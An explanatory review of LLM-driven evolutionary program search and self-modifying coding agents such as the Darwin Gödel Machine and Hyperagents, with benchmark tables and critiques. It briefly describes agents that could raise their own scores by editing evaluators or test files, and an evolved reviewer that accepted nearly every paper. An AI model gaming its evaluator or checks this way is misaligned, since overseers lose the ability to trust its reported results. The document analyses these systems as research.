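| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
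|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
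| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

In this version of the work, from February 2026, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Against AlphaEvolve, sequential sampling did so on four and independent sampling on two. The December 2025 workshop version, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), gives different counts. In one abstract of that paper, the sequential method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on seven problems, and in another, independent sampling did so on eight. For the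 February version, the researchers tuned ShinkaEvolve slightly because its default settings were not competitive, which may explain part of the change.

Apart from the two problems where the three $20 methods tied, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and lost on three. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the result is best treated as a draw. Even a draw is a weak result for ShinkaEvolve, because its extra machinery is supposed to save attempts. Sequential sampling also beat independent sampling on four problems and lost on two, so reusing earlier programs may help a little even without selecting the best ones.

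On the kissing number problem, however, all three $20 methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve. Both baselines found 438 spheres, matching a lattice that mathematicians have known for decades, so the model may have reproduced that lattice.

### Stating the problem well

Gideoni and colleagues also reformulated one problem, the uncertainty inequality, while keeping the search methods the same. The goal is to find a function that makes a certain constant as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's version builds the function from a few polynomials and searches for three coefficients. Every method in the table reached 0.3521, which suggests that this set of functions allows nothing lower. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed more of them. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. AlphaEvolve had improved the earlier bound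 by only 0.0002, so reformulating the problem led to an improvement about 20 times as large. This is only one problem, though, and the size of the gain may not be typical.

Hints in the prompt also affect the results. In circle packing, the aim is to place 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. When the prompt included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for any set of centres, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598 within 1,000 programs. Hints can also make results worse. ShinkaEvolve reached that score in all three runs that started from a minimal program, but in only one of three that started from a program that arranges the circles in rings.

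Finding a good problem statement often takes many attempts. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments, about 210 each. The mathematicians usually began with a rough description, ran short tests, and used the results to change the statement or the scoring before starting runs that lasted several days.

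One participant wanted to cut every edge of a structure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. The score was only the number of cuts, so it didn't show whether the search was getting closer to a better solution. The participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving credit for cutting most of the edges, with a high penalty for each one missed. On kissing numbers, the internal experts found that AlphaEvolve did better when it evolved search programs than when they asked it for the points directly. This may be one reason for the gap in the table.

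Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind. Their study has no control group, so it can't show how much of each result came from the problem statement. But it does show that the mathematicians ran their own search, varying the problem statements and keeping those that worked. Budgets such as a $20 limit on model fees or AlphaEvolve's number of samples leave out this work.

### Agent scaffolds and contests

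The February paper extended the comparison to scaffold design. The task was to write a program that answers questions from the AIME mathematics competition with at most ten calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Testing each scaffold is the expensive part. ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents, could make up to 90 evaluations, ShinkaEvolve tested about 60 scaffolds, and independent sampling tested 50. Each method ran its scaffolds three times on the 30 questions from 2024 and chose the best one, which Gideoni and colleagues then tested on the 2025 questions.

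All three methods lost more than 10 percentage points between the two years. None beat majority voting, a human-designed scaffold that generates several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the tests ten times, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling were indistinguishable.

Lucky scores and harder questions probably explain most of the drop. Figures in the paper imply that scores from three passes through the 30 questions have a standard error of a little over 2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds will look about 5 points better than it is, because the search selects for luck as well as quality. Majority voting also lost about 5 points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the promising scaffolds on more questions before choosing one, independent sampling found a scaffold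 that only matched majority voting.

The third comparison tested independent and sequential sampling against AIDE, a program-evolution system designed for data-science contests, on ten past contests from the site Kaggle. Each method had 24 hours per contest on one GPU. The baselines needed an extra step to fix errors, because the model's first programs almost never ran. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE in six contests, and each of the two reached at least the human median in eight. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only three and reached the median in four. Reusing earlier programs therefore seems to help in these contests, but AIDE's more elaborate way of doing it had no clear advantage over sequential sampling.

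### What changes along a lineage

Final scores do not show which edits produced the gain. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, the May 2026 analysis of 121 runs, used a language model to label every edit. The most common edits changed a numerical setting, but other types were more likely to help. The odds of improving the score were about 1.6 times as high for edits that changed the program's structure or made it more efficient, and 3.6 times as high for edits that brought in an outside library. The last figure is the least reliable because it rests on 104 edits in the one category where the labels agreed poorly with a human's.

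In runs of 100 iterations, the lineage from the starting program to the best one had a median of six steps on the mathematical problems and four on the programming contests, so most iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. The searches also repeated themselves. About 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. Some of these may be routine lines that appear in many programs, but the share of repeated lines rose over the course of nearly every run.

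The analysis also tested how much of the late progress was just tuning. It took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept their structure, and adjusted only their numerical settings with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. With 24 evaluations, this improved 22 of 36 programs. Of the 15 compared with the best score that evolution eventually reached in their run, 13 matched or beat it. In one run on a Heilbronn problem, evolution ended at 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

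This is good evidence that ordinary tuning could replace many of the late iterations on such problems. It is weaker evidence about the early iterations, because the programs tuned in the analysis had already inherited their structure from earlier edits. Using the language model for a few structural changes and a conventional optimiser for the numbers might take less compute.

In a further test, a language model was given the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs again, ten times each. The new programs almost never matched the originals, but typically scored 76% as high. The parent program in the prompt may already have scored that high or higher, in which case the model added nothing, so the result doesn't show that the prompt accounts for most of the gain.

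### Where inheritance helps

ShinkaEvolve beat both baselines on three of the nine problems, by the widest margin on the second autocorrelation inequality. The solutions to both autocorrelation inequalities and Erdős's problem are step functions, which can have any number of steps and so leave more room for gradual improvement than three coefficients do. But sequential sampling did best on the first inequality, so the link between step functions and ShinkaEvolve's wins is weak.

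*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) provides a clearer case. Smith built an agent to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns where particular proteins bind. The agent had to follow the scientific method: state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, test it and explain any gap between the predicted and actual scores. It produced a program that outperformed STREME, a standard tool, and Smith then tested which steps had mattered. He preregistered the main comparisons and eventually tested ten versions of the loop, with ten runs each (nine for one version). The control was the best of 15 independent attempts with the same model, GLM-4.7.

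| Method | Average best score on the training cases | Best program on the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.803 | 0.877 |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Minimal loop | 0.891 | 0.874 |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent attempts with one of the two prompts Smith used for the control. The full scientific method did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. In most versions, the actual score fell within the agent's predicted range only about half the time. The minimal loop gave the model just the problem, the scoring interface, the baseline and the last attempt. It clearly beat sampling on the training score, so inheritance helps in this task when the prompt is short.

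However, the advantage disappeared on held-out data from 53 proteins. In one run of another version, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the training score kept rising. The loop was better at raising the training score, but some of its improvements did not carry over to new data.

Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what the model learned in training, and don't reason beyond it. One task and one model are too little evidence for that conclusion. The held-out column also shows only the best program from each method, and the pools these came from differed in size. A better test would compare typical programs, chosen without looking at the held-out scores.

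The baselines have also been tested mostly on easy problems. Most of the nine mathematical problems have short lists of numbers as solutions, which a program can score in minutes. Gideoni and colleagues did not test the search for matrix multiplication methods, where AlphaEvolve needed 15 mutations. If each mutation built on the last, independent sampling would have to produce all 15 in one program. The calculation with four improvements predicts the largest advantage for inheritance in such cases, and AlphaEvolve's ablation results suggest the same.

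### Stronger models and simpler searches

A stronger base model may need fewer steps. If it can make the four improvements two at a time, with the same 1 in 20 chance for each pair, only two steps remain. Independent sampling then needs 400 attempts and the search that keeps improvements needs 40, so the search's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2,000 to a factor of 10. If the model can write the whole solution in one step, the search has no advantage.

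In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (September 2026), Sander used a script of about 400 lines and one model, Claude Fable 5.1, to improve ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles in a square. The script keeps only the best program so far. In each iteration, it prompts the model for a complete replacement and accepts it if the total score rises. The run took about eight hours on a home computer and cost $27.72 in model fees. Packomania, the website that keeps the records, accepted all ten.

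But the starting program had beaten all ten records before the model changed anything. Over the whole run, the total for 12 packing problems, including two where the script set no record, rose from 59.39 to 59.98. From these figures, at least three quarters of the improvement over the old records came from the starting program. The first five iterations, which cost $4.96, produced nearly all the rest, and the last nine added 0.02 for $22.76. Sander also doesn't report testing how far the starting program would have got with more running time.

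The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles had a lower total radius than the record for 101, so adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. Adding more tiny circles to that packing would also have beaten the records for 103, 105 and 106. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether strong models can replace elaborate search, but it does show that a simple loop and a decent solver can break records that few people have worked on.

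*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) gives better evidence that a model can do more within each step. Its system, Vesper, replaces the single model call with a coding agent that can read files, run its program and fix errors before submitting a candidate. The paper compares Vesper with OpenEvolve on the 26-circle problem, using the same model and 40 million tokens. Vesper scored 2.63599 with 452 candidates, while OpenEvolve scored only 2.54142 with 1,510. Letting the agents look up all earlier attempts in a database did not clearly help.

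Each condition had only two runs, and OpenEvolve was a weak baseline. Gideoni and colleagues reached 2.632 on the same problem by independent sampling for $20, while the OpenEvolve runs cost an average of $245. The experiment suggests that some of the trial and error can move from the evolutionary loop into the agent's work on a single candidate. It doesn't show that evolution is unnecessary, because Vesper kept its islands and parent selection. Ishibashi and colleagues could test this by giving the same agents the same budget without any inherited programs.

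To settle the question for harder problems, researchers would need to compare independent sampling, sequential sampling and full evolution on the matrix multiplication task, using equal budgets and both older and newer base models. If evolution's advantage shrinks as the models improve, elaborate search is mostly making up for weak models. A persistent advantage would mean that some discoveries depend on a long chain of inherited steps.

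## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Program-evolution systems usually don't change their own code. AlphaEvolve, for example, can spend days improving a matrix multiplication solver without changing itself. But a coding agent's scaffold is also a program, so the agent can edit it. If an edit makes the agent better at coding, it may also make the agent better at the next edit.

### From proof to test scores

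Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out an extreme version of this idea in 2003. His *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. According to his overview *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), a Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever is known about its environment, and a formal goal, such as its total expected future reward. It also has a proof searcher, which works through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that using the program to rewrite the machine will increase the expected reward.

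The proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber proved that each rewrite is therefore globally optimal, in the sense that the machine never accepts a small improvement when it would do better to keep looking. The guarantee only covers what the machine can prove from its axioms, so the machine would have to pass up good rewrites whose benefit it can't prove.

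Requiring a proof rules out nearly every change to an agent built on a language model. Whether a tool for running tests helps, for example, depends on how the model uses it, and no axioms describe that. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. They changed the agent and scored it on a coding benchmark. A score is much weaker than a proof because it is noisy, it covers only a sample of tasks, and a change that lowers it today may be the basis of a later improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) deals with the last problem by keeping an archive.

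### One iteration

The archive starts with one simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent. If an agent has solved a share α of its benchmark tasks and has n children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n).

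The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. With three invented agents, the chances are as follows.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

In the experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnosed why the parent had failed a task, although Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as analysing its own logs. The agents could not change the prompt used for this step. The model read the parent's code, the log of the failed task and the hidden tests for that task, then proposed one general improvement and wrote it up as a feature request. The parent implemented the request in a copy of its own code.

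The child then takes 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it takes 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the best two in the archive, it takes another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since 60 tasks cost about $350 in model fees. A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. About half of the children met this condition.

### What 80 iterations produced

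The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and its changes must pass tests it hasn't seen. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The second benchmark was Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made the changes to the agents, but a cheaper model, o3-mini, solved the exercises. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The initial agent scored about the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not easier. The 30.7% score is the better estimate, because choosing the agent with the best score on 50 tasks also selects for luck.

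The improvements to the SWE-bench agent included the following:

- The viewing tool can show a range of lines instead of the whole file.
- The editing tool can replace a piece of text without overwriting the rest.
- The agent checks its own solution, and if it has changed nothing or only edited test files, it starts again, with a limit of three attempts in total.
- It makes several attempts at a task and has a language model choose the best.
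- Later attempts take the earlier ones into account.

These are sensible changes, and developers of coding agents had already made most of them. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 49% on SWE-bench Verified with the same base model and a simple scaffold whose editing tool could already replace pieces of text. OpenHands, an agent designed by people, solves 51.0% of the DGM's 200 tasks with that model. The search therefore started from a deliberately poor design and, without human help, reached about what engineers had already achieved. Part of the gain also comes from using more computation per task to make several attempts. Zhang and colleagues say that the better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

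### Self-modification and the archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Initial agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The second row shows a run without self-modification, in which the scaffolds still evolve but the improved agents never make the edits themselves. It scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench than the full system. The full system also produced working children more often, 51% of the time compared with 33%, which supports the claim that better coding agents are better at changing agents. However, the two runs had the same number of iterations but different budgets. The run without self-modification cost about $10,000 and the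 full run about $12,000 more, so the extra spending may explain some of the 11 points.

Performance drops sharply without the archive (last row), but that version keeps building on its latest agent even after a change that made it worse. A fairer baseline always builds on the best agent so far, and the archive improves on that by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The lineage of the final SWE-bench agent twice included a child that scored lower than its parent (at iterations 4 and 56), and a search that only extends the best agent could have missed that route.

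Eight to ten points on 50 Polyglot tasks is only four or five tasks. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They didn't compare the DGM with writing many scaffolds independently, the baseline that matched ShinkaEvolve in Gideoni and colleagues' scaffold experiment.

### A better scaffold or a better model

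The base model stays fixed during a run, so all of the gain comes from changes to the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvements depend on that model by running the initial and evolved scaffolds with other models.

| Benchmark | Model | Initial scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
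| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold transferred well, helping Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than the model it had evolved with. Switching to the newer model did not improve the initial scaffold's score but added 9.5 points to the evolved scaffold's. A scaffold that makes the model overwrite whole files, as the initial one did, can evidently keep a better model from scoring higher.

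On Polyglot, the result is nearly the reverse. The evolved scaffold more than doubled o3-mini's score but added only about one point for either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but a one-point gain is too small to support that. The search probably fixed problems that o3-mini had with the initial scaffold and the Claude models did not. Moreover, switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet while keeping the initial scaffold gives 32.0%, slightly more than o3-mini reaches after 80 iterations of self-improvement.

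The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the scaffold evolved on Polyglot. This is the best evidence that the SWE-bench search found general improvements, because nothing specific to SWE-bench could help with exercises in Rust or Java. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial scaffold.

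### How far to trust SWE-bench Verified

That evidence has become more important because OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, dropped it in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark as flawed and describes OpenAI's audit on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions.

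The faulty tests matter little for the DGM because they mainly limit scores near the top, and its best agent still failed half of its tasks. Leaked solutions are a bigger concern, since a score of 50% may partly reflect memorized solutions. But the initial and evolved scaffolds used the same model, so memorization can't easily explain the difference between their scores. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have seen more of the solutions than its predecessor. If so, some of the 9.5 points it added are not real progress.

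The DGM's selection of tasks was also narrow. All 200 come from three of the full benchmark's 12 projects, and about three quarters come from one, the web framework Django. An agent could become good at finding its way around Django without improving as much elsewhere.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM chooses parents mainly by their own scores, but the aim is to find agents whose descendants will do well. An agent might score highly because of a complicated workflow that is hard to extend, while a weaker agent with clean code and a good editing tool might produce better children.

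Wenyi Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) to address this mismatch. It scores each agent by the pooled results of its *clade*, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 5 and 6, while agent B solves 8 and its two children solve 11 and 12. The DGM's formula gives A almost twice B's chance of being chosen. But A's clade has 21 successes in 60 attempts (35%) and B's has 31 (52%), so the Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B.

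The system tries to choose parents whose future descendants will do well, but the pooled results only estimate this, so it adds some randomness. For each agent, it draws a success rate at random from the range that fits the clade's results so far, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it can still produce the highest draw. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a weak child agent after a few failures.

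*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the theorem behind the link to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Under reasonable assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could reproduce that machine's decisions. The pooled scores used in place of the proof searcher are meant to approximate these values, but the theorem doesn't establish how closely they do.

Wang and colleagues compared their Huxley-Gödel Machine with the DGM and with SICA, an earlier agent that edits its own code and always builds on its best version. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, all starting from 40.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours, compared with 1,231 for the DGM. On Polyglot, it reached 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours, and the DGM reached 27.1% in 2,385. Its lead over the DGM is two tasks on each benchmark, which could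 easily be chance. The difference in computing time is much larger, though CPU-hours don't include the language model's own computation.

The "human-level" development of coding agents claimed in the paper's title means that the best evolved agent matched the best human-designed agents on another version of SWE-bench, not that it programs as well as a person.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

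Self-improvement in the DGM depends on the benchmark testing coding, the same skill the agent needs to modify itself. There would be no reason to expect an agent evolved to write better poems to get better at editing its own code. People also wrote the prompt for the diagnosis step with coding agents in mind, and the DGM can't change it.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It cannot edit the base models, the evaluator, the tasks or the rule for choosing parents, partly because an agent that could edit its evaluator might simply raise its own score.

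With the DGM's settings on Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The DGM reached a slightly higher 30.7% but started from a stronger agent, so the gains are similar. The main tests were in two other fields. In the first, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the second, it wrote reward functions, which score a simulated four-legged robot's movements during reinforcement learning. The robot's task was to walk forward during the search and to raise its body as high as possible in the held-out test. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs of 100 iterations each.

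| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hyperagent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM adapted to each field by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Baseline designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Most of the rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review came from learning to reply with "accept" or "reject". The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Guessing would score about 0.5, since one agent in the search accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time. The remaining 0.2 is better judgement. The zeros for the reduced versions are medians of five runs, so in at least three of those runs each version failed to learn even the answer format.

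In the robot task, a reward based directly on height teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, and the hand-adapted DGM often got stuck at that solution. The hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump. Even so, the difference in scores between hyperagents and the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant in either field, so the advantage of hyperagents is that nobody had to adapt them by hand.

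### Whether better improvers transfer

If hyperagents become better at improving agents, a meta agent evolved in one field should also help in another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a third task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They took meta agents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards, choosing those whose descendants had improved the most, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. They then stopped these meta agents from changing further and gave each one 50 iterations to produce a better grader.

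| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The improvement came with the meta agent. All five runs with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.55, while the best run without any transfer gained 0.13. Agents transferred from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing.

The evolved meta agents had built tools for themselves. Some recorded scores across generations, and some wrote notes about what had worked. In one note, an agent recorded that a change to the paper reviewer had made it accept 94% of papers, and proposed a stricter rule for borderline cases. Tracking scores and keeping notes are not specific to reviewing papers, so they could plausibly help with other tasks.

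But the starting score was again zero because of the answer format, so the test partly measures whether a meta agent notices and fixes a simple fault. The initial meta agent, which had only its one-line instruction, mostly failed to do so in 50 iterations. The advantage did not last when Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, which was not a significant difference. The transferred skills sped up early improvement, but there is little evidence that they raise the score agents can eventually reach.

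Transfer also helped less when the starting point was good. A transferred meta agent raised the accuracy of a human-designed grader on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The improvement came mostly from giving more partial marks, and the new grader recognised fewer of the fully correct solutions.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the hyperagents soon adopted a version of a well-known formula that gives a bonus to options with few trials. The average score over the two fields was 0.491 with the rewritten rules, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was significant.

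Self-accelerating progress would require each round of improvement to make the next one faster or larger. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown this, and that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be responsible. The fixed base model is another likely reason, since a scaffold can only bring out what the model can do.

### Changing the weights as well

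Later systems mostly reduce the resources needed to change the scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own scaffold while it works on a task, mainly by writing new tools. This avoids a two-week search, but the base model is still fixed.

Other systems update the model's weights. In SEAL, by Adam Zweiger and colleagues (2025), a language model writes its own training examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that improve its later answers. After training on examples it had written about a text, the model correctly answered 47% of questions about that text without having it in the prompt, compared with about 33% before. But repeated updates made it forget what it had learned earlier. In Self-play SWE-RL, by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues (2025), one model learns by inserting bugs into real programs and repairing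 them. It gained about 10 points on SWE-bench Verified, though the benchmark's usual problems apply to this result.

In both cases, people wrote the training procedure, and the model can't change it. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover also train the model during a search, but they evolve the solution to a problem, not the agent. None of these systems rewrites both its scaffold and its training procedure.

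In the original DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new base model, but left this for future work because of the computation it would take. At most stages, testing a child of the DGM costs a few hundred dollars. If each child also had a new base model, the system would have to train that model before running the first test.

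## What slows evolutionary search down

A search that had to train a new base model for every candidate could test very few of them. Tests that take little compute remove this limit, but each further improvement still tends to take more attempts than the last, and some candidates score well without being good.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose a search makes independent attempts at a problem and their scores follow a bell curve. The table shows how far the best attempt lies above the mean, on average.

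| Attempts | Best score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If the quality of independent attempts follows a bell curve, the best of the first 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the next 999,000 add only about 1.6. Returns diminish more slowly if a few rare attempts are far better than the rest. But records become rarer whatever the distribution, because the Nth independent attempt has only a 1/N chance of being the best so far (ignoring ties). On average, a search sets about 7.5 records in its first 1,000 attempts and 7 more in the next 999,000.

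Inheritance changes the calculation because each generation can start from a higher mean. Animal breeders estimate the gain with the breeder's equation:

R = h² · S.

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average score is above their whole generation's average. R, the response, is how far the children's average is above that same generation's average. The heritability h² is the share of the parents' advantage that the children keep. It is below 1 when part of a parent's score was luck or when mutation breaks some of what made the parent good.

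For example, suppose 1,000 programs have an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the best 100 become parents. The top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so S is 17.5. With a heritability of 0.4, the children average 50 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 57. If the spread and heritability stay the same, the average reaches 120 after ten generations and 11,000 programs. That is 7 standard deviations above the starting average, and independent sampling would need nearly 800 billion attempts to produce one program that good.

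In practice the spread shrinks, because the children of 100 similar parents are more alike than the original 1,000 programs. Suppose the standard deviation falls by 20% per generation. The gains are then 7.0, 5.6, 4.5 and so on, and they never total more than 35 points, however long the search runs. Over successive generations, the best program's score typically rises only from about 82 to 85, whereas the best of 11,000 independent samples scores about 89. Inheritance therefore helps only while mutation keeps supplying useful variation.

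Useful mutations also become rarer as candidates improve. On the function with one hill, the chance that a mutation helped fell from about half at the start to 8% near the top. Language models seem to run short of new ideas too, since *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* found that they add back deleted lines.

Most score curves in that analysis jump a few times early and then stay flat for a long stretch. In the median run, the best program appeared after 75% of the iterations on mathematical problems and after 49% on programming contests, so a typical contest run did not improve in its second half. Sander's circle-packing run flattened even sooner, after five of its 14 iterations.

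But a flat stretch doesn't prove that a search has finished. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) used OpenEvolve on 11 problems in computer systems. One was to finish a job before a deadline while running it on spot instances. These cloud machines typically cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones, but the provider can take them back at any time. Within the first 90 iterations, the evolved policies began tracking how often spot instances had recently been available, and by iteration 180 they had adjustable safety margins. The best policy, which sometimes waits for a stable machine instead of taking the first one on offer, came at iteration 389 of 400. Its average cost savings were 7% higher than those of the best published policy.

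Searches can also gain speed by testing more candidates at once instead of running more generations. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one inequality using 2 to 20 parallel threads. With 20 threads it beat the published bound much sooner, but it needed more language model calls in total. The breeder's equation suggests one reason. Choosing 1 parent in 100 instead of 1 in 10 takes ten times as many children, but raises the selection differential only from 1.75 to 2.67 standard deviations. Using those extra children to run ten times as many generations could bring up to ten times the gain, provided the variation lasts.

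### What a fixed budget buys

The number of generations a search can run depends mainly on how long it takes to score each candidate. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and an evaluator can time it in seconds. But a training recipe (the choice of architecture, optimiser, data and settings) can be scored only after a model has been trained with it.

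The next table compares what $10,000 buys if a GPU costs $2 per hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, and if each edit by a language model costs 5 cents. The edit price is consistent with the spot-instance search, which cost less than $20 for 400 iterations, or under 5 cents per iteration.

| What the search changes | Test of one candidate | Cost per candidate | Candidates | Generations of 20 |
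|---|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel | 10 seconds on one GPU | $0.056 | 180,000 | 9,000 |
| A recipe, tested on 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens | 83 GPU-hours | $167 | 60 | 3 |
| A recipe, tested on 7 billion weights and 140 billion tokens | 4,100 GPU-hours | $8,200 | 1 | 0 |

In the kernel search, about 90% of the money goes to the language model, so a faster evaluator would hardly help there. In the recipe searches, nearly all the money goes to the evaluator.

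A larger budget would pay for more recipes per generation, but a new recipe can't become a parent until its test finishes. The test with a billion weights takes about ten hours on a machine with eight GPUs, so even with unlimited machines like that, the search could complete only two or three generations a day. A kernel search might complete one every minute or two.

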